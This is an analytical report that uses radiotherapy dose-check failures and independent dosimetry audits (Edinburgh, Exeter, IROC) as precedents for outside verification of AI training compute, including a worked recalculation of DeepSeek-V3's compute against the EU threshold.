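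| Dependence in THERP | Shared fraction c | Undetected, of 100 faulty plans |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 5 |
| Low | 5% | 10 |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 19 |
| High | 50% | 53 |
| Complete | 100% | 100 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for these percentages and recommended revising them once there were data. Engineers have used them unchanged ever since. Yang and Park made a first attempt to measure the dependence, using records of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%.

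Each of those estimates depends on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, and one person performed both actions, so the numbers do not carry over to two physicists, but the pattern is more useful. Dependence was weaker when the two actions used different parts of the display or were different types of task, which fits the idea that a check shares fewer errors if it is done differently. But dependence was stronger between actions that called for different mental activities. Yang and Park suspect that these pairs, such as a diagnosis followed by the response to it, were stages of one continuous task.

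### Edinburgh: the same slip twice

The 2015 Edinburgh overexposure shows how much the calculation method can matter. The treatment used two beams from opposite sides of the neck, and 82.6% of a beam's surface dose reached the target. The hospital's written procedure told planners to double that percentage and divide the full 20 Gy prescription by the result. Halving the prescription and leaving the percentage alone works equally well, since 20 ÷ 1.652 and 10 ÷ 0.826 both give 12.1 Gy at the skin. Forgetting to double in the first method, or to halve in the second, gives twice the correct dose.

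The first planner, a radiographer, wrote 82.6% on the prescription sheet instead of 165.2%. The rest of the arithmetic was right, but the skin dose for each beam came to 2,422 centigrays (cGy, or hundredths of a gray) instead of 1,211, and the setting to 493 MU per session instead of 246.

A second radiographer then did the calculation separately. According to the Scottish Government's report, the two radiographers each took the prescription from the sheet independently, sat at different desks and compared answers only when both had finished. Arthur Johnston, the inspector who led the investigation, found no reason to doubt this. The two people therefore worked fully independently of each other, but they used similar depth tables and the same method, and the second radiographer reported making the same slip.

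Both radiographers had planned such treatments correctly before, so the error was not purely systematic. One estimated having planned about five in the previous four years, and the other between three and eight. But they shared a situation that made this slip likely. Of the 181 neck treatments the hospital planned from 2012 to 2015, 121 used a single beam from behind, which needs no doubling, and only 53 used this pair of beams. The calculation also looked so simple that neither radiographer consulted the written procedure. Both told the inspector that they would have been less likely to make the mistake if the method had been to split the dose between the beams.

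The hospital's methods had once been more varied. According to the Scottish Government's recommendations, staff used two in-house computer programs, "T" and "Check", to calculate and check treatments until autumn 2013. Because of some doubt about whether "T" suited the hospital's new accelerators, a memo told radiographers to do both calculations from the data tables. National guidance from 2007, *Towards Safer Radiotherapy*, recommended that a second operator check the calculation, "preferably using a different method and a separate data set". Johnston thought it highly unlikely that two calculations done that way would have given the same wrong answer.

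The guidance gives reverse checking as an example of a different method. It starts from the machine setting and works back to the dose. Here, 493 MU at 0.983 cGy per MU gives 485 cGy at the skin, and 82.6% of that is 400 cGy at the target. Two beams give 800 cGy, twice the prescribed 400 cGy per session. But a checker who forgot the second beam would stop at 400 cGy, see that it matched the prescription and approve the plan. A new method lowers the chance of repeating an error, but by less if it still contains the step that went wrong.

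### How the software came to agree

The next check did use a different method. A third radiographer entered the prescription and the manual result into the hospital's information system, Aria, and transferred them to RadCalc, the program that Wegener and colleagues later tested in Würzburg. RadCalc calculated the monitor units (MU) from the prescribed dose and the arrangement of the beams. With the correct 200 cGy from each beam, it would have given about 244 MU, half the planners' 493, and the difference would have far exceeded the hospital's 2.5% action level.

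The gap was a factor of two, which in a treatment with two beams suggests that somebody has counted the dose twice. The staff instead blamed RadCalc, which they thought handled this arrangement badly. One radiographer told the inspector that with this type of calculation "it gets muddled up", and that it felt as if "you have to make the RadCalc fit the calculation". Two people had separately reached the same wrong manual figure, and the staff's confidence in it made the second check's correct result look like a fault.

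A fourth radiographer tried and failed to reconcile the numbers, so the staff called in a physicist whom colleagues considered the expert on the program. Nobody went back to the manual calculation. At some point someone changed the dose per beam from 200 to 400 cGy, and RadCalc then gave 488 MU, within 1% of the planners' figure. Two of the radiographers accepted that they might have altered something on the screen, though neither remembered doing so. The physicist was fairly certain of not having changed the data.

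The hospital's instructions for RadCalc, which the Scottish Government's report reproduces, are one possible explanation. For this arrangement, staff had to create an extra calculation point in the middle of the neck and then "enter the prescribed dose per fraction". This meant the dose from one beam, 200 cGy, but a reader could easily take it to mean the full 400 cGy for the session. The hospital had revised the instructions that year without retraining the staff. The program's makers told the inspector that they recommended importing the point from the planning system, which is simpler and avoids most of the typing.

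After the change, RadCalc correctly calculated how to deliver 400 cGy from each beam, which is what the planners had calculated by mistake. The program still used its own method, but its case input now contained the planners' error. In terms of the formula, the check went from not sharing the error to sharing it completely. The 1% agreement was no evidence for the manual figure, because it appeared only after someone altered the input.

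The program gave two signs of this. When the Scottish Government's investigators recreated the change, an alert showed that the beams' combined dose exceeded the prescribed dose per session by 100%. The physicist said that such alerts sometimes appeared when a plan had more than one reference point, so this one "didn't ring alarm bells". The alert also vanished whenever the user moved to another screen. The second sign was a figure on a different screen that read 200% when it should have been 100%. The radiographers knew which buttons to press but did not understand the calculation well enough to see what the numbers meant.

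An outside checker could make the same mistake when estimating training compute from hardware. The checker often has to assume a utilisation, and assuming 60% gives an estimate twice as large as assuming 30%. If the checker tries several values and keeps the one that reproduces the developer's figure, the match shows only that some value can reproduce it. For the match to count as evidence, the assumed utilisation has to be based on something other than the developer's figure, and the checker should fix it before seeing that figure.

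Johnston recommended that if the two figures differ by more than the action level and the reason is not immediately clear, staff must recheck both sides, including the source data, how they were entered and the manual calculation. The Edinburgh staff rechecked only the figure they distrusted, which happened to be the correct one.

He also suggested a cruder check that needs no calculation. For common treatments, the monitor units fall within a predictable range, so a hospital can keep a list of expected values and flag any plan outside it. He noted that the settings were also far higher than normal in an earlier accident in Glasgow, in which a teenager, Lisa Norris, received 58% more radiation than intended. A list based on past settings depends on almost none of the calculation behind a new plan. Although this check would not detect an error of 5%, it should flag a setting that is twice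 the usual one.

In Edinburgh, that last comparison relied on the judgement of the radiographers who ran the accelerator. Experienced staff can usually tell whether the number looks right, even for uncommon treatments. The radiographers told the inspector that they had probably been concentrating on positioning the patient, which was difficult, and on the daily scans that confirmed the position. The patient received 40 Gy instead of 20 Gy. Staff discovered the error on 29 September, 11 days after the last session, while completing the file.

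### What nobody could reconstruct

The second radiographer had done the manual calculation on a loose sheet of paper and thrown it away at once, which was normal practice at the hospital. The remaining record showed only that the two radiographers had agreed, so the inspector had to take the second radiographer's word that the second calculation used the same method and went wrong at the same step. The account is plausible, and the investigation found no wrongdoing or negligence. But without the sheet, nobody can rule out a simpler explanation, for example that the second radiographer glanced at the first answer.

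The software left a fuller trace. The hospital had saved the final screens, which showed 400 cGy instead of 200 cGy, but the investigators had to repeat the data transfer to see what the screens had looked like before the change. They still could not establish the most important facts, who had made the change and when, and the people involved could not clearly remember. A log that recorded a name and time for each change would have shown both.

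Staff training records were also incomplete. The Scottish Government's report says that radiographers were supposed to practise by checking at least 15 manual calculations in RadCalc, but there was no written record that any of the four had checked any. A signature confirmed the physicist's training, but the completed exercises were gone because the head of the department had said that staff need not keep them.

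Nobody had falsified anything, but the records were poor. Even with legal powers, full access to the hospital and interviews with everyone involved, an inspector could not establish how one number on a screen had changed from 200 to 400.

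## How outsiders audit a hospital's dose

The inspector in Edinburgh arrived after the treatment had ended and had to work from records and memories. Outside auditors of radiotherapy usually send their own detectors to the hospital, ask the staff to irradiate them, and compare the measured dose with the dose the staff believe they delivered. This kind of audit is a closer precedent for checking an AI developer than the routine second check, which normally stays within one department.

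### Exeter, 1988

In February 1988 the Royal Devon and Exeter Hospital fitted a new cobalt source to one of its treatment machines. Physicists had to calibrate it by measuring its dose per minute, which staff use to calculate every patient's treatment time. The calibration was wrong, and patients received 25% too much radiation. Recording the dose rate as 20% too low would cause an overdose of that size (1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8). As at Riverside, recalculating treatment times from the same figure could not have exposed the error.

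The error lasted five months. Tony Speller, a local MP, described it in the UK Parliament (Hansard, 1990). Patients told nurses that the treatment was burning them, but no consultant heard of the complaints. In July the hospital rechecked the calibration and missed the error. The health authority then agreed to join a national comparison of treatment machines, which found the error. A later ministerial answer in Hansard puts the number of patients treated on the machine at 207, although Speller had said 217. The health authority accepted that its employees had been negligent and dismissed two physicists.

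According to *Radiotherapy dosimetry audit* (Clark, Aird and colleagues, 2015), the national comparison had almost no funding, so volunteers did the measuring with equipment lent by manufacturers. One physicist visited every department in a region, then took the equipment to the next region and made the first measurements there with the physicist who would take over. They covered more than 60 centres, and any centre whose dose was off by 5% or more had to find out why. The volunteers measured each machine's output afresh, so they did not rely on the incorrect figure that everyone in Exeter had trusted. Clark and colleagues say the discovery of that error led directly to formal quality management in British radiotherapy.

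### Detectors by post

Visits are slow and expensive, so several auditors send detectors by post. The International Atomic Energy Agency started doing this in the 1960s. The Radiological Physics Center in Houston, Texas, monitored more than 1,800 institutions in early 2012 and had the largest programme in 2013. It has since become part of the Imaging and Radiation Oncology Core (IROC), and both appear below as IROC.

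*Quality Assurance for Clinical Trials* (Ibbott, Haworth and Followill, 2013) describes how IROC audits a hospital's dose. Once a year, IROC sends the hospital a lightweight platform and small acrylic blocks containing detectors. Staff follow IROC's instructions to irradiate a block with each of the hospital's beams, then report the dose they believe they gave and how they calibrate the machine. They post everything back to Houston, where IROC reads the detectors, corrects the readings for known effects such as signal fading over time, and compares the result with the hospital's stated dose.

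If the two differ by more than 5%, IROC calls the hospital and reviews its procedures and paperwork. If that does not explain the difference, IROC sends someone to measure the beam on site.

The 5% limit allows for the detectors' uncertainty, which has a standard deviation of 1.5%. If these errors are normally distributed, a perfectly calibrated beam will fail less than once in 1,000 tests, so a failure almost always indicates a real error in the beam. A pass is weaker evidence, because a beam that is actually 4% too strong will still pass about three times in four. An error of 25%, as in Exeter, has practically no chance of passing.

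Each year, 5–6% of the American beams IROC tested were outside its limits at the first measurement. At least one beam failed at 10–20% of institutions each year, and IROC's visits to hospitals, with a different type of detector, gave similar results. The failures were spread across many hospitals: between 1998 and 2008, 41% of the institutions had exactly one failure, and far fewer had two or more. Ibbott and colleagues conclude that a serious calibration error can happen anywhere at any time, for instance when a hospital installs a machine or hires inexperienced staff. An auditor who tested only hospitals with a bad record would therefore miss most of these errors.

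### A phantom in place of a patient

The mailed blocks test a beam's output under simple conditions. They provide little evidence of whether a hospital can plan and deliver an intensity-modulated treatment. To test that, IROC sends a phantom built to resemble part of a patient.

The head-and-neck phantom contains two target regions that represent tumour and one that represents a healthy organ. The hospital scans the phantom, plans a treatment that meets IROC's instructions and delivers it on its own accelerator. It then returns the phantom with the digital plan. IROC reads the detectors and a sheet of film from inside the phantom and compares the measured dose with the dose the plan predicted.

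Between 2001 and 2011, 763 institutions irradiated the phantom 1,139 times. IROC passed a result if the measured dose was within 7% of the plan and the edge of the high-dose region was within 4 mm of its planned position. Of these irradiations, 929 (82%) passed. The pass rate rose from about 69% when the phantom was new to 91% at the end of the period. The limits were generous, and if IROC had allowed a dose difference of only 5%, 69% of all the irradiations would have passed.

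Hospitals have improved since then, but their results depend heavily on the treatment. *Comparison of Clinical Trial and Non-Trial Pass Rates for IROC Houston's HN* (Mehrens, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives results for X-ray treatments. *Trends and Challenges*, a 2026 review, covers 15 years of phantoms irradiated with protons, a newer and less common beam.

| Phantom and beam | Years | Irradiations | Passed |
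|---|---|---|---|
| Head and neck, X-rays | 2001–2011 | 1,139 | 82% |
| Head and neck, X-rays | 2015–2020 | 945 | 94% |
| Lung, X-rays | 2015–2020 | 1,105 | 86% |
| Head and neck, protons | 2009–2024 | 65 | 91% |
| Lung, protons | 2009–2024 | 91 | 63% |
| Liver, protons | 2009–2024 | 76 | 57% |

The figures count irradiations, not hospitals, so some hospitals are counted more than once because they try again after a poor result. Results were also worse for the spine than for the head and neck. In *Dose calculation errors as a component of failing IROC lung and spine phantom irradiations*, Edward, Glenn and colleagues report a 22% failure rate for the spine phantom between 2013 and 2019.

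A high pass rate also depends partly on the limit chosen. Stephen Kry, a physicist at IROC, calculated in *IROC Report on IMRT Phantom Follow-Up Developments* (2017) that about 10% of head-and-neck irradiations still failed at limits of 7% and 4 mm, but that 30% would fail at 5% and 3 mm. He found the pattern of the failures worrying. In most of them, the dose had the right shape and position but was too high or too low throughout. It is hard to see how a hospital could make that mistake with a phantom and not with its patients.

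IROC's phantom can reveal problems that hospitals' own reports miss. IROC took 113 institutions that had completed another auditor's test, in which they planned a standard case, measured the plan with their own equipment and sent in the results. All 113 passed that test, but 20 failed when they irradiated IROC's phantom. Those 20 had met their own criteria and may have reported their results accurately, but a planning exercise cannot expose faults in scanning the patient, transferring the plan or delivering it.

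### Why the auditor needs its own reference data

A hospital may fail a phantom test because it misjudged the machine's output, modelled the beam badly in its treatment planning system or delivered the plan inaccurately. The test result alone does not show which error occurred. To narrow down the cause, IROC recalculates the plan, which requires a description of the accelerator that does not come from the hospital.

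IROC has standard figures for different types of machine because its physicists have visited hospitals for decades and measured several thousand beams. They found they could sort the measurements into 96 combinations of manufacturer, model and beam energy. If a hospital's figures differ noticeably from the standard ones for its type of machine, the hospital has often made a measuring error. Of the 156 institutions IROC visited between 2005 and 2011, it questioned the basic X-ray calibration at 8%, the wedge factor at 32% and the data for small fields at 40%. The posted blocks check only the basic calibration.

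IROC has recalculated doses for real patients in clinical trials. Its staff combined the field size, monitor units and other settings from the hospital's records with IROC's own figures for the machine, so this second check used independent reference data but relied on the hospital's case inputs. They found errors in 39% of 1,506 patient records from 2004 to 2008. About 1% of the records had a systematic error that would affect every patient treated with the same machine or device, and 11% had an error that affected one patient.

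The other 27% of submissions had transcription errors, meaning that the data the hospital had sent to the trial's organisers did not match its own treatment record. The hospitals had no obvious motive to misreport, and an auditor could find these errors only by looking at the underlying record. A developer's published compute figure could differ from its raw logs for equally innocent reasons.

Kerns, Stingo and colleagues (2017), in *Treatment Planning System Calculation Errors Are Present in Most Imaging and Radiation*, tested how good the auditor's data were. They recalculated 259 head-and-neck phantom plans with a standard beam model for each class of accelerator, then compared both this result and the hospital's own calculation with the measured dose. On average, the standard model was more accurate, which surprised the researchers because a hospital's model describes its particular machine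 and should have the advantage. The result suggests that accelerators of the same type differ less from one another than hospitals' descriptions of them do.

Kerns and colleagues counted a hospital's calculation as considerably wrong if IROC's was more accurate by at least 2% on average, or by 3% at a single point, and chance could not explain the difference. They found 45 such cases, 13 among the 19 phantoms that had failed and 32 among the 240 that had passed. About one in eight of the phantoms that passed under IROC's generous limits therefore had a considerable calculation error.

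### Recalculation against the hospital's own measurement

When a hospital returns a phantom, IROC also asks for the results of the hospital's own measurement of the plan. In a 2018 conference talk, *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement-based IMRT QA methods in detecting unacceptable plans*, Kry compared those results with IROC's recalculation to see which would have predicted that the phantom would fail.

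Of the 337 phantoms, 18 had failed. The hospitals' own measurements flagged one of the 18 (6%), while the recalculation flagged 13 (72%). The recalculation used commercial software, Mobius3D, with IROC's standard beam models and the plan files the hospitals had sent in. It had lower specificity, raising more false alarms about phantoms that passed than the measurements did.

With a sample of only eighteen, the 95% confidence interval for the recalculation's detection rate is wide, from about 49% to 88%. But the interval for the hospitals' measurements ends at about 26%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Kry also compared the methods without fixing a limit, using the area under the curve, which is the probability that a test gives a worse score to a randomly chosen failing phantom than to a randomly chosen passing one. Guessing would score 0.5, the hospitals' measurements scored 0.60,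 and the recalculation scored 0.79. The journal version, published in 2019 with 339 phantoms, also looked at modest errors, where the phantom passed but agreed poorly with the plan. Neither method was good at finding those.

Sun Nuclear, which makes some of the detectors the study criticised, published a long reply, *Addressing Misconceptions on IMRT Quality Assurance* (2021). Some of its objections are sound, despite the company's commercial interest. The researchers counted a hospital's measurement as a pass if a single point agreed within 3%, or if more than 90% of points passed a gamma test at 3% and 3 mm. Many physicists consider these limits too loose. The researchers also pooled results from good and bad detectors. With tighter limits, the phantom measurements at Würzburg had caught most of the faulty plans. But loose limits cannot fully explain the hospitals' poor results, because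 Kry's team reported that their methods also did badly at 2% and 2 mm. The team acknowledged that it had tested measurement as hospitals practise it, and had not shown that measurement cannot work.

Sun Nuclear also points out that no recalculation can detect a drift in the accelerator's output or a plan file corrupted on its way to the machine. The phantom failures were a favourable test for recalculation because most involved calculation errors. Among failures caused mainly by faulty delivery, the ranking could well be reversed.

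Mehrens, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Survey results of 3D‐CRT and IMRT quality assurance practice*, asked 1,455 institutions what they do when a plan fails their own measurement. Nearly all measure again, and 84% may make a new plan. But 30% may change the passing criteria for that case, and 17% may note the result and treat the patient anyway, usually after trying other steps. A hospital cannot loosen IROC's limits.

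Hospitals can now buy software that provides some of the auditor's independence. *Comprehensive Patient-Specific Intensity-Modulated Radiation Therapy Quality Assurance Comparing Mobius3D/FX to Conventional Methods* explains that Mobius3D comes with beam models based on IROC's data. During set-up, the hospital compares these models with its own planning system and can adjust them. If it adjusts them until they match the planning system, it may copy that system's errors into the check.

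For training compute, the equivalent of IROC's reference data would be a collection of measured utilisation figures from many training runs, sorted by chip type and model size. An outside checker could use it to judge whether a developer's stated utilisation was plausible. The checker would still need to know how many chips the developer used and for how long, just as IROC needs the hospital's plan.

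### Why hospitals take part

IROC's main leverage in the United States is access to clinical trials. A hospital that wants to use intensity-modulated treatment in trials sponsored by the National Cancer Institute must first pass the phantom test (Glenn 2018, *Treatment Planning System Beam Modeling Parameters Exhibit High Variation Among Radiotherapy Institutions*). Nearly 70% of American radiotherapy centres take part in cooperative trials to some extent, so the requirement reaches most but not all of them. In Britain, the national peer-review standards for cancer services require departments to join the audit network, whether or not they do research.

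Trial organisers have their own reason to insist on audits, because differences in the dose hospitals deliver under the same protocol can hide the effect of the treatment being tested. Ibbott and colleagues cite a trial of a drug for head and neck cancer in which departures from the radiotherapy protocol affected the results more than the drug did.

When a hospital fails, trial auditors keep the result anonymous and help find the fault, and the hospital can irradiate the phantom again. Many hospitals request the test even when no trial requires it, because they want to know whether their doses are right. Of the 945 head-and-neck irradiations in the 2015–2020 figures, 402 were not for a trial, and their pass rate was 93%, almost the same as for the others. A developer whose corrected compute figure would bring it under a stricter law has less reason to welcome such help, so an arrangement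 that relies on goodwill would probably work less well for developers.

### What an audit can miss

The staff know that the phantom is a test, so they can give the job to their best planner, take more time and check everything twice. Mehrens and colleagues suggest that extra care may explain why lung phantom results were slightly better outside trials (89%) than in National Cancer Institute trials (84%), because the hospitals outside trials may have been setting up a new system and paying closer attention. This is a guess, and all the hospitals in the comparison knew they were irradiating a phantom.

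Extra care during a test prevents slips but does not correct a faulty beam model. Phantom results are therefore probably a fair guide to faults that a hospital does not know it has, but a poor guide to how often its staff make mistakes on a busy day. The Edinburgh overdose was a mistake in one patient's setting, and auditing a correctly calibrated accelerator would not have prevented it. Knowing about the test matters much more if the organisation wants to mislead the auditor, because it can prepare to act differently from normal.

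An auditor also has to decide which measurements count. *On the sensitivity of TG‐119 and IROC credentialing to TPS commissioning errors* describes eight detectors in the head-and-neck phantom. Six are in the target regions, and their readings must agree with the planned dose within 7%. IROC also reads the two in the healthy organ but doesn't apply this limit to them, so a hospital can pass with a larger dose error there.

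Timing is another weakness. Hospitals in the trials programme install about 230 new machines a year, and a calibration error on a new machine can affect patients until the next audit. In Exeter, five months passed before that audit.

The organisers of the British comparison that uncovered the Exeter error had planned to test each department's treatments in two arrangements, one with a fixed distance from the source to the skin and one with the target at the point around which the machine rotates. They lacked the time and money for both, so they let each hospital use its most common arrangement. Clark and colleagues think that testing both might have exposed another serious error, in a planning system, years before anyone found it. For the next national comparison, of electron beams, the organisers obtained government funding and employed a full-time auditor.

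## Recalculating training compute from disclosed figures

An outside checker needs figures from the developer to recalculate training compute, and few developers publish enough of them. The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough in December 2024 for its model DeepSeek-V3. The model is now two years old, but its report includes the inputs for both usual methods.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

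### Counting from the model's design

The architecture-based estimate for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model is trained on.

The 6 is the approximate number of floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, and each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass works out how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many operations, or 4 FLOP. Training one billion parameters on one trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP.

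Many models are mixtures of experts, which contain many subnetworks but use only a few for each token. For these models, N must be the number of active parameters, those used for a single token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. A checker who used the total would get a result 18 times too high.

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones, because the compute it requires depends on the length of the text. The error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's result of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. Only about 5% of that model's training used very long texts, and the difference would be larger for a model trained mostly on them.

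Reinforcement learning causes a larger error. The model writes many answers, software scores them, and the developer trains the model on some of them. Writing a token takes a forward pass, about 2 FLOP per parameter, whether or not the developer trains on it. If the developer trains on one token in ten, each token used in training takes 6 + 10 × 2 = 26 FLOP per parameter, more than four times the formula's 6. Synthetic data, meaning training text that a model has written, creates the same problem if the developer generates far more than it keeps.

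### Counting from the chips

The hardware-based estimate is

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Developers often combine the first two factors into chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). Under the Commission's guidelines, if the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. If the chips are of different types, the developer uses a weighted average of their peak speeds. Erben and colleagues note that in a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half hour. They would therefore let developers report averages instead of a log for every chip.

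A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. Numbers can be stored in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and halving the bits typically doubles the speed. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format, so the format matters only for choosing the right peak speed. That choice is difficult when a run mixes formats. If two jobs in different formats share a chip, Erben and colleagues advise using the peak speed of the format with fewer bits, which may overstate the compute.

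Very small number formats can cause confusion about what the compute figure measures. For networks with one-bit parameters, Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the architecture-based formula could fall to about 0.16. They divide 6 by 38, the factor by which such a network reduces energy use. A developer who used the lower number would report only a small fraction of the operations its chips had performed, because the factor of 38 measures energy savings rather than operations.

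Utilisation is the hardest factor to find out. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, gives 30% to 50% for large runs. Its worked example is an OpenAI image model from 2020. OpenAI had said only that training took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, so Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation:

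2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

At 50% utilisation, the same chip-days would give 1.35 × 10^22.

Reinforcement learning complicates this method too, because chips run less efficiently when a model is writing answers. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes utilisation of 15% to 35% for ordinary training on the type of chip DeepSeek used. For reinforcement learning, it assumes 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. A checker who applied 30% to chip-hours that ran at 5% would get six times the true compute.

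The hardware-based method covers everything the chips did, whatever the training technique. For that reason, and because it reveals less about a model's design, Erben and colleagues prefer it for regulation. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design when it can, because the hardware-based method needs a utilisation figure that Epoch usually has to guess. A regulator can ask the developer for that figure.

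### DeepSeek-V3 through both methods

DeepSeek (2024) reports 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for the main training run, known as pre-training. The architecture-based estimate is therefore

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

An outsider can check the number of parameters. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts them layer by layer from the dimensions in DeepSeek's report. Those counts imply that each of the model's 61 layers uses about 0.58 billion parameters per token, or 35.6 billion in all. The output layer adds 0.9 billion, for a total of nearly 37 billion. DeepSeek also published the model, so anyone can count the parameters in the files.

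The files do not show how many tokens DeepSeek used. The three stages in the report's training schedule, of 10 trillion, 4.3 trillion and 0.5 trillion tokens, sum to the reported total of 14.8 trillion. But DeepSeek wrote both the schedule and the total, so the match does not independently confirm the figure.

For the hardware-based estimate, DeepSeek gives 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s. That is 54 days, which fits its statement that pre-training took less than two months. The H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At full speed the chips would have performed

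2.664 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 = 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

The cost summary in DeepSeek's report does not include utilisation, so the checker has to infer it. Dividing the estimated training compute, 3.3 × 10^24 operations, by the 9.5 × 10^24 the GPUs could have performed at peak speed gives 35%, well within the usual range.

However, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits. If the chips' 8-bit peak is twice their 16-bit peak, they reached only half as large a share of the 8-bit peak. Denain and Wu use an 8-bit peak for the H800 that is only about 1.5 times the 16-bit peak. The difference may arise because Nvidia has sold chips of this generation in versions with different speeds.

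| Peak speed, FLOP per second | FLOP at full speed | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 9.89 × 10^14 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 35% |
| 8-bit, 1.51 × 10^15 (Denain and Wu) | 1.5 × 10^25 | 23% |
| 8-bit, 1.98 × 10^15 (twice the 16-bit speed) | 1.9 × 10^25 | 17% |

A share as low as 17% of the 8-bit peak is plausible here because some of the arithmetic still ran in 16 bits or more, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication between chips. But a checker who applied the 35% utilisation normal for 16-bit training to the 8-bit peak would get 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the architecture-based estimate.

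With DeepSeek's dimensions and a text length of about 4,000 tokens, attention takes roughly 3.1 × 10^10 FLOP per token, compared with 2.2 × 10^11 for the simple formula. Including it raises the estimate by 14%, to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the implied 16-bit utilisation to 39%. Later training to handle longer texts and follow instructions added 124,000 chip-hours, about 5% of the pre-training total.

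### What agreement between the methods shows

A recalculation like this catches gross mistakes. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), which tests research reports written by AI systems, includes a report that gave DeepSeek-V3's total as 2,788 million chip-hours instead of 2.788 million. On 2,048 chips, that would have taken about 155 years. An AI fact-checker spotted the thousandfold error, but it also wrongly said that the training cost of $5.6 million was an outside estimate that DeepSeek's paper did not contain. The paper gives $5.576 million, based on an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. A human reviewer agreed with the fact-checker's verdict, which was correct but partly based on this false claim.

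The implied utilisation of 35% for DeepSeek-V3 shows that the reported figures are consistent with one another, but not that they are true, because DeepSeek supplied both the token count and the chip-hours. The checker added only the chip's peak speed and a rough idea of normal utilisation.

The two estimates may also both depend on the reported token count. DeepSeek says that pre-training took 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens. Multiplying that by 14.8 gives exactly 2.664 million, the reported total. This suggests that DeepSeek calculated the total from a rate and the number of tokens, rather than by adding up the chips' logs. If so, a wrong token count would change both estimates by the same proportion. If the true count were 20 trillion, both estimates would be 26% too low, and the implied utilisation would still be 35%.

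A utilisation figure from the developer can make the comparison completely circular. Developers commonly calculate utilisation by multiplying the number of tokens processed per second by the FLOP each token needs, then dividing by the chips' combined peak speed. If a checker puts that figure into the hardware-based formula, the chips and the peak speed cancel out:

chips × time × peak speed × (tokens per second × 6N) ÷ (chips × peak speed) = 6 × N × D

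The second estimate is then the first one rearranged, so the two will agree whatever the truth is.

Fixing the range of utilisation in advance makes a better test. With Erben and colleagues' range of 20% to 60%, DeepSeek's chip-hours at the 16-bit peak imply between 1.9 and 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The reported 14.8 trillion tokens are consistent with that range, but so is any number from about 8.5 to 25.6 trillion. The test also assumes that the chip-hours are right.

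Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates, and they treat a disagreement of more than tenfold as evidence that the developer has broken the rules. This is a very loose action level, since they also note that two honest estimates normally differ by no more than a factor of two. A regulator could question developers about much smaller gaps without raising many false alarms.

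But a developer could pass at any action level by changing the reported token count and chip-hours to match. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two methods cannot detect fraud. They suggest adding an estimate based on energy use, and investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. The energy figure would help most if someone other than the developer had recorded it.

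### How close the figures need to be

A physicist may investigate a 5% difference between two dose calculations. For training compute, the Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes to be accurate within 30%. The two methods of estimating compute differ by more than that on average, with an average difference of a factor of 1.4 in a comparison shown by Erben and colleagues of 23 models for which both estimates were possible.

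Physicists can check doses to within a few percent because they have measured how each beam behaves and can put a detector where the dose should be. No comparable set of measurements exists for utilisation. Erben and colleagues say that both methods only approximate the true amount of compute.

A loose estimate will do if the figure is far enough from the threshold. The table shows which estimates leave it unclear whether a model exceeded the EU's higher threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The last three rows use the margins of error from Epoch AI's database, which Epoch expects to contain the true figure 90% of the time.

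| Margin of error | Estimates that leave the question open |
|---|---|
| 5%, as for a radiation dose | 9.5 × 10^24 to 1.05 × 10^25 |
| 30%, the Commission's limit | 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Factor of 2, between the two methods | 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 |
| Factor of 3, Epoch AI's "confident" | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 |
| Factor of 10, "likely" | 10^24 to 10^26 |
| Factor of 31, "speculative" | 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26 |

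DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would be below the threshold even if the figure were wrong by a factor of two. The chip-hours alone are nearly enough to show that the model is below the threshold, without any estimate of utilisation. Even at full 16-bit speed for all 2.788 million hours, the chips would have performed 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still below it. To exceed the threshold in 8-bit arithmetic, they would have had to sustain more than half of the higher 8-bit peak in the earlier table, about three times the share they seem to have reached.

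If a reported figure of 9 × 10^24 has a 30% margin of error, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. Repeating the calculation won't narrow that range, so the checker needs better inputs, such as the raw logs.

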